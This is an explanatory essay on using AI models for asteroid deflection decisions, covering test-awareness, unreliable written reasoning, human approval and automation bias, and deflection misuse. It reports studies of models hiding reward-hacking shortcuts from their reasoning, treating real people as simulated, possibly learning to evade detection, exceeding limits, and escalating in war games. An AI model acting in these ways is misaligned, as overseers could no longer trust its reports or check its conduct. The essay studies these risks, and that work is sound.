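The opposite error, treating a real asteroid emergency as an exercise, could be just as serious. A model might make this error because nearly every asteroid emergency in its training material was invented. Space agencies have published a series of fictional asteroid scenarios with orbits, risk corridors and casualty estimates, while only one real asteroid has ever set off an international warning.

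Suppose that only one in 1,000 of the asteroid emergencies a model might face is real. Suppose also that the details of the current case are 100 times more likely to appear in a real emergency than in an exercise. The chance that the case is real is then

(1 × 100) / (1 × 100 + 999 × 1) ≈ 9%.

Even a model that reasoned perfectly would conclude that it was probably being tested. The details would have to be 999 times more likely in a real emergency than in an exercise to make the odds even, and organisers try to make exercises realistic, which keeps that ratio low. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) similarly argues that developers probably don't yet use models for high-stakes tasks in general, so a model given one could reasonably suspect a test.

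No published study seems to have measured how often models mistake a real emergency for a test. The closest figures come from ordinary use. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models classified transcripts of real coding work as tests about half the time. In both cases, researchers asked the models about this directly, which may have encouraged suspicion.

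Models also mistake real situations for simulations without being prompted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) says OpenAI has reported signs that a model believed it was in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal use. The paper itself, written for the UK AI Security Institute, investigated a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 treated real people outside the test as simulated.

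A model that mistook a real deflection decision for a test might become more cautious, as in the war experiment, and reject a risky mission that was still the best option. Or it might take less care because it thought nobody could be hurt. The mistake would do no harm if the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, but the war experiment gives little reason to expect that.

An exercise cannot fully measure this error, because a model that identifies it as an exercise is correct. Researchers could test for the error better during the next real warning by giving models the observations as they arrive, asking for advice without acting on it, and checking whether the models treat the case as real. Most such warnings will probably end harmlessly, so this test would not show how a model behaves when an impact is certain.

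Operators could also give the model ways to check whether a threat is real, such as access to the public risk lists of NASA and ESA. This would help only if the model accepted the lists as real, and a sufficiently suspicious model could treat them as part of the exercise.

### Relying on written reasoning

Overseers could read a model's written reasoning to find out why it recommends a mission, or whether it thinks it is in an exercise. But the reasoning doesn't always match what the model does. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn.

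Training can make written reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

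Under the penalty, the model could improve its score either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A model planning a deflection could take shortcuts too. It might skip a slow simulation of whether an impact would break up the asteroid and reuse a result from a different asteroid. If it left this out of its written reasoning, the argument would still look orderly to overseers who read only the text, and they would have to run the simulation themselves to catch the problem. A judgement about which country should bear more risk is harder to check than physics, because there is no calculation to repeat.

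METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. In August 2026, METR also published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had exceeded their limits.

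### From wars to asteroids

Much of the trouble in the war games came from having an opponent. Each model had to guess what its rival would do and could gain by bluffing. An asteroid does not respond to threats, and its path follows known physics, so a model can check a proposed push with an orbit program and get the same answer every time. A model's tendency to threaten rivals in a war game is therefore weak evidence that it would plan a deflection badly.

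A deflection still involves governments with conflicting interests, so the effect of which country a model advises is more relevant. Testers could check for this effect by swapping the names of the countries in the northern and southern corridors while keeping the asteroid, the populations and the chances of success the same. If the recommendation changed, they would have to find out whether the change reflected a legitimate difference, such as how well each country could evacuate people, or a bias towards some countries.

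The deadline effect may also carry over to deflection missions, because governments cannot move their launch dates. A model might recommend waiting for years, then switch to the most drastic method as the last launch date approached. That switch could be correct, since delay can leave a nuclear device as the only method still strong enough. Testers would need to compare the model's advice with what is physically possible at each date, instead of treating every late change as an overreaction to the deadline.

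The war games are hardest to apply to decisions about nuclear devices. Reluctance to use nuclear weapons is usually a good sign in a war, but it could make a model reject the only method that would work against a large asteroid. A model too ready to use them might choose a nuclear device when an ion beam would be enough. The war games cannot show which error is more likely, because their nuclear options were for threatening or attacking people.

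Governments may not leave this choice to a model in any case. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether a device aimed at an asteroid is a weapon, but those governments are unlikely to let a model decide to use one just because it might not legally count as a weapon.

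Inconsistent answers are easier to deal with in an asteroid emergency than in a war, because there is usually time to ask again. Operators could run a model 1,000 times, varying the wording of the briefing, and give officials all the results. If it recommended south 700 times and north 300 times, officials would know that the choice was close or that the model was reacting to the wording. Even if all 1,000 answers were south, that would not show that south was right.

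## Would human approval catch a wrong recommendation?

Governments could require a person to approve a model's recommendation before anyone launches or detonates anything. This safeguard works only if that person would notice a bad recommendation and could do something better instead.

The case for requiring human approval is strongest when an act is irreversible, because no later check can catch a mistake. Nobody can undo an impact the way astronomers can correct a mistaken forecast the next night. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* (2025), the asteroid scientist Patrick Michel says that a mission against 2024 YR4 was feasible but "would not have allowed us any error." Who gives the approval also matters. In *Planetary Defence Decision Tree* (2023), Byers, Boley and Hook argue that the answer to "Who decides?" could affect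 the outcome more than the choice of deflection mission.

The opposing case is that people are the least reliable part of planetary defense. *Even If We Can Stop a Dangerous Asteroid* (Bartels, 2019) reports that political and legal experts gave asteroid scientists this warning at a conference. One of them, Petr Bohacek, said that "we do not have much of a good track record" on global issues and that national interests shape even well-meant decisions.

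Politicians also plan for the short term, and the leader who funds a mission will rarely be in office when it succeeds. Leaders may struggle to believe in the threat as well. In *Popular Impact*, Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023) cite a survey in which people ranked an asteroid impact as the second least likely of 100 possible dangers. Respondents were right that impacts are rare, but the same instinct could make an official slow to accept a real warning.

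In the first case, a reviewer approves a bad plan, and in the second, a reviewer refuses or delays a good one. The same reviewer can make both mistakes, and a measure that reduces one can increase the other.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can make them follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

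In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The survey took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

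*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

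The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions had an AI adviser, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to count cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it as rejecting the advice.

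Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. It is sensible to trust a machine more when it has been tested, but this depends on accurate information about its reliability. Nobody has a measured failure rate for a deflection system, so the people approving its recommendations would lack that information.

Specialists make such mistakes in their own field too. In *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI help, they changed their estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the other, where the AI's estimate was. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make these wrong changes more common, but it seemed to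 make the resulting errors larger.

Much of the older evidence comes from people who had little reason to care about being right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like their own work. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

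A panel reviewing a deflection plan would care a great deal about the result, but checking the plan would take much more effort than looking again at a picture of an aircraft. In an experiment described in *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra work.

People can also become worse at reviewing an AI system's recommendations when the system is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Governments would consider only a very accurate system for deflection decisions. An official who had watched it succeed in fifty exercises would have good reason to trust its next recommendation,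 and less practice at catching its mistakes.

One useful precaution is to have people decide for themselves before they see a machine's advice. According to *Trusting the Tool (2026)*, this makes them rely on it less. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. An orbit calculation meets that condition because another program can repeat it, but a ten-page argument for pushing an asteroid north instead of south does not. A well-written argument might persuade people without giving them anything to check.

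These experiments mostly tested individuals making quick judgements. None shows how often a panel with months to deliberate would approve a bad deflection. *Confirmation bias (2025)* reports two studies of people judging an AI system that is usually but not always right, and stresses that it is hard to give these people useful help.

### A false alarm in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

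Petrov could compare the alarm with other information. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was also an engineer who knew the system was new and had faults. Even so, he later said he had been far from certain.

His judgement is a good argument for keeping a person in such decisions, but one success is little evidence of how often people get them right. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information.

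Doubting an asteroid warning could also have different consequences from doubting the Soviet alarm. Petrov's report gave his superiors time to see whether radar picked up any missiles. An official who dismissed a real asteroid warning as too strange to be true might miss the only launch date for a mission that could stop the asteroid.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths.

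American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps people choose targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible without it.

The Pentagon had not released its findings on the Minab school strike by late November. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, summarised in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years earlier, and some analysts had noticed, but the main targeting database still listed the site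 as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that investigators found an analyst's note that others had missed because the military's systems were not connected.

How far AI was at fault is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who thought the compound had probably been on a human-made target list for years, and that a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

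If that is right, human approval was in place and didn't prevent the strike. Albergotti explains that people would normally have reviewed the target in the 24 to 48 hours beforehand, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. They could have carefully checked the recommendation against the database and found that the two agreed, because both contained the same error.

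The speed of the campaign may have made this worse. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that people had very little time to review each target. But 63 people working eight-hour shifts could review a thousand targets in a day, spending half an hour on each, so a shortage of reviewers is at least partly a choice. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased review also cited cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

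A deflection would be a single decision, so a government could assign hundreds of people to check it. An error in a shared database is a more relevant problem than a shortage of reviewers. If the AI system and its reviewers all used the same wrong estimate of the asteroid's mass, every reviewer could check the plan carefully and still approve a bad one.

### Approval as cover

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting wrong advice. Green argues that the policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems, because a government can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm. That person may then take the blame for a failure that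 began with the choice of system.

A government might admit that nobody can show how often a deflection system recommends a bad plan, then adopt it anyway because the president has to approve each plan. The president's approval would make the decision look safer without making the recommendation any better.

One reply is that Green's evidence came largely from people who were poorly placed to judge. The West Point results suggest that trained people do better, and an imperfect check can still catch some errors. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, but proposes designing institutions to guard against both problems instead of giving up on oversight.

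Green does not want to remove people either. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case. Space agencies could collect some of that evidence by planting errors in the recommendations they give to exercise panels and counting how many the panels catch. By the arithmetic used for a machine's clean record, a panel would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row to show that it misses fewer than 5%.

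### What a reviewer needs

Human approval is a real check only if reviewers have enough time, information that does not come from the system they are checking, the competence to judge the plan, and the authority to refuse it. There must also be an acceptable fallback if they refuse. How many of these conditions would be met depends on the warning time.

| | 14 years | Six months | A few hours |
|---|---|---|---|
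| Main decision | Which mission to build and which way to push | Whether to use a spacecraft that already exists, and whom to evacuate | Whom to warn |
| Time | Months | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| Independent information | Other orbit centres, other mission studies and perhaps a reconnaissance mission | Other orbit centres, but probably no good measurement of mass | Other monitoring programs using the same few observations |
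| Competence | Many specialists, who have practised in exercises | Few specialists, especially on nuclear devices | Staff who see a few real cases a year |
| Authority to refuse | Governments, with no rule for settling disagreements | Leaders of the country that owns the spacecraft | Warning centres and emergency services |
| Safe default | Ask for another plan, for a while | None | Issue the warning |

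With 14 years of warning, human approval could be a serious check, because governments could have a second team prepare its own plan before seeing the AI system's and wait for a reconnaissance mission to test the assumptions. Authority is the weakest condition, because a country in the risk corridor could not block an American mission, although a U.S. president could refuse to launch it. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (Kendal, 2026) argues that the discovery of 2024 YR4 showed the need for international agreements that are ready to use before a threat appears.

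Six months is too short to build a spacecraft, so leaders could approve a deflection only if a suitable one already existed and was ready. To deflect a large asteroid, the spacecraft would probably have to carry a nuclear device. Reviewers could check the asteroid's orbit with other programs, but they might have no way to test its assumed mass. Few people would be qualified to judge whether the explosion would break the asteroid into dangerous pieces.

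With a few hours of warning, deflection is impossible and the asteroid is probably small. An official who insisted on reviewing the calculation could use up the time when a warning would help. Most of the injuries at Chelyabinsk came from broken glass, so a message telling people to stay away from windows could prevent many of them and would do little harm if it were wrong. It therefore makes sense to let software send such a message unless a person stops it. An order to evacuate a city is different, because people can die in a hurried evacuation.

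### When refusing is also dangerous

In most systems that require human approval, refusing is the cautious choice. A bank that declines a suspicious payment can still make it later, and a general who calls off a strike leaves the target intact. But if an asteroid is on course to hit Earth, refusing to approve a mission to stop it can let the impact happen.

A calculation shows when human review reduces harm. Let w be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, and a the chance that the reviewer refuses a right one. Let the harm be 1 for carrying out a wrong recommendation, k for refusing any recommendation, and 0 for carrying out a right one.

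Without review, the expected harm is w. With review, it is

w × [(1 − c) + ck] + (1 − w) × ak.

Review is therefore better when

k < wc / [wc + (1 − w)a].

Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time, and the human reviewer rejects 80% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. Review then helps only if rejecting a recommendation does less than 30% as much harm as carrying out a wrong one.

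With 14 years of warning, refusing might mean a delay of only a few months, so k could be well below 30%. With six months of warning, refusing might mean that the asteroid hits, so k could be close to 1, and the same reviewer would do more harm than good on average. If a wrong recommendation meant only too weak a push, refusing it could be even worse than approving it.

Making the reviewer better at catching errors helps less than making them less likely to refuse right recommendations. A reviewer who caught every wrong recommendation but still refused 10% of right ones would raise the limit on k only from 30% to 34%. One who still caught 80% of wrong recommendations but refused only 1% of right ones would raise it to 81%. When most recommendations are right and refusing is harmful, the main danger is a reviewer who refuses too often.

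This supports the argument that people are the weak link, but only if the system is right 95% of the time. Nobody can show that for a deflection system. If it were wrong half the time, the original reviewer would help as long as refusing did less than 89% as much harm as carrying out a wrong recommendation. Officials would have to decide how much review to require without knowing w, the number that matters most.

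Governments can reduce k, though, by having a second plan ready, so that a reviewer who refuses the first can switch to it at once. Without one, the reviewer has to approve the only plan available or accept the impact.

### Choosing what people choose between

An adviser without the power to make a decision can still influence it by choosing which options to show. Albergotti compares Maven to a food delivery app because it suggests targets and helps rank ways of striking them. The user still chooses, but from a list the software helped produce.

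An AI system planning a deflection might compare 10,000 combinations of method, direction and launch date and show officials three. Even if every figure it gave them were correct, its choice of which three to show could determine the outcome. In the earlier example with ion beam spacecraft, pushing north required two spacecraft and pushing south required four. Each spacecraft had a 90% chance of working, so adding one spare to either mission would change the comparison.

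| | No spare | One spare |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, north | 81% | 97% |
| Chance of success, south | 66% | 92% |

If the system shows the northern mission without a spare and the southern one with a spare, the southern mission looks better, at 92% to 81%. If it shows the northern mission with a spare and the southern one without, the northern mission leads by 97% to 66%. Officials who saw only one of these comparisons might not realise that the difference came mostly from the spare.

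The system could also influence the choice through the timing of its report. In the 2025 exercise, if the comparison had arrived in June 2028 instead of April, every method except kinetic impactors would have missed its primary launch date without anyone rejecting it. Kinetic impactors could push the asteroid only south.

Even the order of the questions can affect the outcome. Suppose three governments vote on the three deflections in the exercise, two at a time, and rank them as follows.

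| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | North | South, total | South, partial |
| Government B | South, total | South, partial | North |
| Government C | South, partial | North | South, total |

North beats the total southern deflection by two votes to one, the total southern deflection beats the partial one, and the partial one beats north. Whichever option the governments leave until the second vote will therefore win. An adviser who knew their preferences could get any of the three results by proposing the order of the votes, even though each government would have voted freely. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785.

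This can happen even if the system isn't designed to manipulate anyone. A program that shows only its highest-scoring plans will leave out options it scores too low. Human advisers also choose which options to present. In the April 2024 exercise, officials discussed three that participants had prepared the day before. But a panel of experts usually includes people who disagree and can object to what is missing, whereas a single AI system may give its reviewers no sign that it left anything out.

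Reviewers could ask for the best plan in each direction and for each method, all with the same number of spares, and have another team prepare its own list. They would then know more about the options they were rejecting, but they could still miss one that was on neither list.

### Whom the public trusts

Leaders who approve a deflection will have to defend it to the public, so it also matters whose advice the public believes. In February 2023, Melamed and colleagues surveyed 2,971 adults in the United States and Britain. Participants ranked five sources of information about planetary defense: scientists, their own head of government or state, a foreign leader, the UN Secretary-General and private space companies. Scientists were by far the most common first choice. The national leader and the Secretary-General were popular second and third choices.

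The survey's list did not include AI, and chatbots were still new at the time. The survey can't show whether people would trust an AI system's recommendation, or whether scientists' endorsement would make them trust it more.

Participants also rated their support for hypothetical missions on a scale from 1 to 5. An early mission with a kinetic impactor and several countries taking part scored about 4.0. Support fell by 0.65 points if the mission used a nuclear device, 0.59 if it launched late and 0.56 if one country acted alone. If those effects simply add up, a late nuclear mission by a single country would score about 2.2. In an emergency with six months of warning, that could be the only kind of mission available for leaders to approve.

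The survey gives some reason to doubt that voters would insist on national self-interest. Respondents generally felt a moral obligation to protect other countries, even rivals, from an asteroid, though the strength of that feeling varied. But they were not told that protecting another country might move the risk corridor across their own.

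## Could deflection be misused, and does AI change that?

The deflection dilemma is that the means of steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. Plans for deflection usually assume that whoever moves an asteroid wants it to miss. Writers raised the dilemma in the early 1960s, according to Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis for philanthropists, and the astronomer Carl Sagan made it widely known in the 1990s.

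### The case for waiting

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, supported a search for dangerous asteroids but opposed building the means to deflect one before anybody had found a threat. Their argument has five premises:

1. Catastrophic impacts are rare. An asteroid large enough to disrupt civilisation hits Earth every few hundred thousand years, so the chance in the next century is one in a few thousand.
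2. Warning times are long. A good survey would probably find such an asteroid decades or centuries before it hit, which would leave time to build a deflection system.
3. The technology works in both directions. Aiming a harmless asteroid at Earth is harder than turning a dangerous one away, but not ten or a hundred times harder.
4. Suitable asteroids exist. Nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer 1991 OA, one of the best candidates they knew of, into Earth in 2070.
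5. Somebody might do it. In 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself, and careless technicians could also cause a disaster.

Sagan and Ostro concluded that the yearly chance of misuse was unknown but "probably much higher" than the chance of a natural catastrophe. They calculated that an impact killing 1.5 billion people every 500,000 years would average 3,000 deaths a year, while smoking was killing about 3 million. Waiting would therefore add little danger, and later technology would probably be cheaper and safer.

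Tedeschi (1994), in *Protecting Earth From Comet/Asteroid Impacts Through International Cooperation*, was less willing to wait. Tedeschi argued that engineers build weapons and rockets for specific missions, so they may not be able to adapt existing ones quickly to stop an asteroid, and a new system would take years to design, build and test. Tedeschi worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Sagan and Ostro had warned that parts of the defence establishment liked asteroid defence because their budgets were shrinking. But the National Science and Technology Council's estimate of at least three years, even for a well-defined spacecraft, supports the point about building times.

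The case for waiting is much stronger for large asteroids than for small ones. Astronomers have found about 95% of those wider than a kilometre, and no known asteroid above 140 metres has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years. But most asteroids between 140 metres and a kilometre wide were still undiscovered in 2024, and astronomers found 2024 YR4 less than eight years before it might have hit Earth. Comets from the outer Solar System may give only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against them was probably unaffordable and would bring even less acceptable risks.

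### Counting the chances for misuse

According to a figure quoted from *The Deflection Dilemma*, a chapter that Sagan and Ostro wrote with Alan Harris and Gregory Canavan, a system that could change an asteroid's speed by about one metre per second would have about 100 opportunities for misuse for every time it was genuinely needed.

Simple geometry gives a similar result. To an approaching asteroid, Earth is a disc of radius R. A push along the asteroid's orbit can move the point where it passes Earth by a distance D in either direction along a line. An attacker could therefore use any asteroid that would pass through one of two strips, each as wide as Earth and D long, on either side of the disc. The strips have a combined area of 4RD and the disc has an area of πR², so

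chances of misuse per natural impact ≈ 4D / πR.

The table uses the earlier formula for displacement, 3 × Δv × t, and assumes that the attacker pushes ten years ahead.

| Speed change | Displacement | Chances of misuse per natural impact |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 mm/s (DART's effect on Dimorphos) | 2,600 km | 0.5 |
| 1 cm/s | 9,500 km | 2 |
| 10 cm/s | 95,000 km | 19 |
| 1 m/s | 950,000 km | 190 |

*Planetary Defence* (Byers and Boley, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that nearly doubles these displacements, and so the values in the last column. Under this rule, the speed change needed to move an asteroid's closest approach by one Earth radius is 3.5 centimetres per second divided by the lead time in years. Under either rule, a speed change of one metre per second gives 100 chances per natural impact with about three to five years of lead time, so the quoted figure is plausible.

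The ratio of opportunities for misuse to opportunities for use rises with the strength of the push and the time available. A system that could do only what DART did would offer fewer opportunities for misuse than for use, but one strong enough to stop an asteroid at short notice would offer a great many for misuse.

Sagan and Ostro's own article implies a far higher ratio. They estimated that about once a century, one of the roughly 100 known Earth-crossing asteroids at least a kilometre wide would pass close enough for someone to steer it into Earth. If astronomers found all 2,000 or so, there would be 20 such passes a century, or 100,000 in the 500,000 years between natural catastrophes. They don't say what change in speed they assumed, but it would have to be far more than one metre per second.

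RAND, an American research organisation, also assumed stronger pushes when it studied asteroids as weapons in *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* (2002). It calculated that for every asteroid that hits Earth, about 3,600 pass within the Moon's distance. But making an asteroid hit Earth when it would otherwise pass at half that distance would take a speed change of several tens of metres per second, about ten thousand times what DART achieved. Sagan and Ostro thought any single push above about one metre per second would break an asteroid apart, so an attacker would need many smaller pushes.

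Even a correct ratio measures only opportunities for misuse. With 190 opportunities for each natural impact, misuse would be more frequent than natural impacts if people successfully used more than one in 190, and we can't determine from geometry whether they would.

### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

Founders Pledge argues that hardly anyone would try to use asteroid deflection as a weapon. Deflection only has to make an asteroid miss Earth, while an attack has to hit one small target. RAND estimated that a 1% error in the push could move the impact point by about 1,000 kilometres. To be sure of damaging a particular large target, an attacker would have to control the push to within one part in 10,000.

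Kinetic impactors are nowhere near that precise. Before DART, experts thought β could be anywhere from 1 to 6, so they could not predict the push to within a factor of two. An impactor may also be able to push a given asteroid in only one direction, as in the 2025 exercise. An attacker who wanted precision would need a slow method, with regular measurements and corrections.

RAND found that an attack with a deflected asteroid would take at least months from decision to impact, even after years of preparation. In that time, other countries might notice the changed orbit, threaten the attacker or push the asteroid away again, and the political dispute behind the attack might end. A government with nuclear missiles could instead strike within about half an hour, choose its target and keep the rest of its arsenal.

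But defenders would not always have the advantage. RAND concluded that if defenders discovered the changed course only in the last few days before impact, a nuclear device might be the only way to stop even a modest asteroid, and the pieces could spread the damage over a larger area. Sagan and Ostro also worried that an attacker could hide nuclear explosions behind the asteroid.

The destructive power of asteroids is also easy to exaggerate. Founders Pledge reprints the political scientist Daniel Deudney's figure of 4 million megatons for an asteroid 100 to 300 metres wide. NASA's figure for a 300-metre asteroid is 2,000 megatons, so the small asteroids that would be easiest to move are far less powerful than Deudney's figure suggests. Asteroids more than a kilometre wide could do global damage, which is why RAND doubted that anyone would believe a threat to use one.

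A ruler or a cult that wanted to kill as many people as possible would not mind that a deflected asteroid is an imprecise weapon. Founders Pledge argues that armies want only limited, useful damage, but calls this its weakest argument, because the Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military value and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo seemed to want mass death. It replies that such attackers have cheaper options, especially biological weapons. Sagan and Ostro were concerned because they knew of no way other than deflecting an asteroid for a few nuclear weapons to destroy global civilisation. But a ruler would need loyal engineers and a programme that ran undisturbed for years.

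In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord judges a self-inflicted asteroid impact extremely unlikely but possibly still a bigger risk than a natural one. Both can be true because natural catastrophes are so rare. If a kilometre-wide asteroid hits every 500,000 years, a successful attack with one is the greater danger if its yearly chance is above one in 500,000. Nobody can estimate human behaviour precisely enough to tell whether it is. For asteroids of 140 metres or more, Nugent and colleagues estimate that the natural risk is about 45 times higher than for kilometre-wide ones, so misuse would have to be about 45 times more likely to outweigh it.

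Deudney expects the danger to grow if people settle other parts of the Solar System. A colony on Mars could attack Earth without suffering the effects, and would be closer to the main asteroid belt. Founders Pledge accepts that the risk could rise but thinks that a society able to move large asteroids at will would have faster and more accurate weapons. No such colony exists, so both positions are conjecture.

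### Accidents, shifted danger and suspicion

A deliberate attack is the most dramatic risk, but three others need no wish to hit Earth.

Asteroid mining could lead to accidental impacts. In Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf suggests that companies might move asteroids to make them cheaper to exploit. Each move might be very safe, but a large industry would make thousands. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of eventually causing an impact, 10,000 moves would bring the total to about 1%. Scharf also warns that surveys concentrate on finding new objects and do not systematically recheck those already catalogued. Nobody has yet moved an asteroid for mining.

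The best-supported risk is that a deflection shifts danger onto another country. A government would not need to search for a suitable asteroid, because one would already be coming, and it would not need to aim precisely. It could choose the direction that suited its own people, or stop pushing once its own cities were safe. The 2025 exercise showed how easily a weak push could leave the asteroid on course to hit another country.

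A government could also endanger other countries by keeping quiet about an asteroid. Johnson (2025), in *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense*, finds no explicit duty in the space treaties to warn them. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state had to warn foreign ships about a minefield in its waters, but Johnson doubts that this duty clearly extends to natural objects in space. Secrecy would be difficult, because amateur astronomers and IAWN's members would probably publish what they saw.

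Planetary defense could also serve as cover for weapons. *Planetary Defense* (Garretson and Kaupa, 2008), written by two US Air Force officers, proposed giving the lead on deflection to a body such as US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. The American Foreign Policy Council warns that other countries' work on asteroid defense could help them track or attack satellites and put nuclear capabilities in space. Rivals have grounds for suspicion, but neither source shows that any program is a cover for weapons.

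Suspicion can be dangerous in itself. After the Chelyabinsk explosion in 2013, a Russian politician blamed a test of new American weapons, and Johnson reports that many witnesses at first thought the explosion was a nuclear strike. A country that believed its rivals could steer asteroids would have another reason to mistake a natural impact for an attack.

### What AI might change

Nobody has attempted an asteroid attack, with or without AI, so AI's effect on the risk is largely conjecture.

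AI would probably make it easier to design a trajectory. An amateur worked out a fairly accurate risk corridor for 2024 YR4, and an AI agent could search more than 43,000 known orbits for asteroids that a given push might bring to Earth. But design is a small part of the job, because an attacker would also need rockets, spacecraft and a launch site. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) estimated that a deflection campaign would cost about $1 billion per launch, and RAND thought asteroid weapons would be a bigger undertaking than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for about $20 billion in 1996 dollars.

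AI could matter more by reducing the number of people who would have to agree to misuse deflection. Suppose each person involved in a plot has an independent 2% chance of exposing or stopping it. A plot that needs 200 people would then have a 1.8% chance of surviving, while one that needs 20 would have a 67% chance. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that AI would reduce the number of people needed, because AI agents could take over much of the design, navigation and spacecraft control. People would still have to build and launch the hardware. An AI system might also refuse to help, although a determined government could train one that wouldn't.

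An attacker might not need to own a spacecraft to tamper with a deflection. Founders Pledge imagines a doomsday cult that breaks into the control system of a real deflection mission and disables it, leaving the asteroid on course. Hijacking a harmless test to hit Earth would be much harder, since engineers would not have built the spacecraft to aim that well. Some evidence suggests that AI could help with the break-in. Claude found bugs in widely available software that people had missed for years, and an attacker could exploit such bugs before defenders fixed them.

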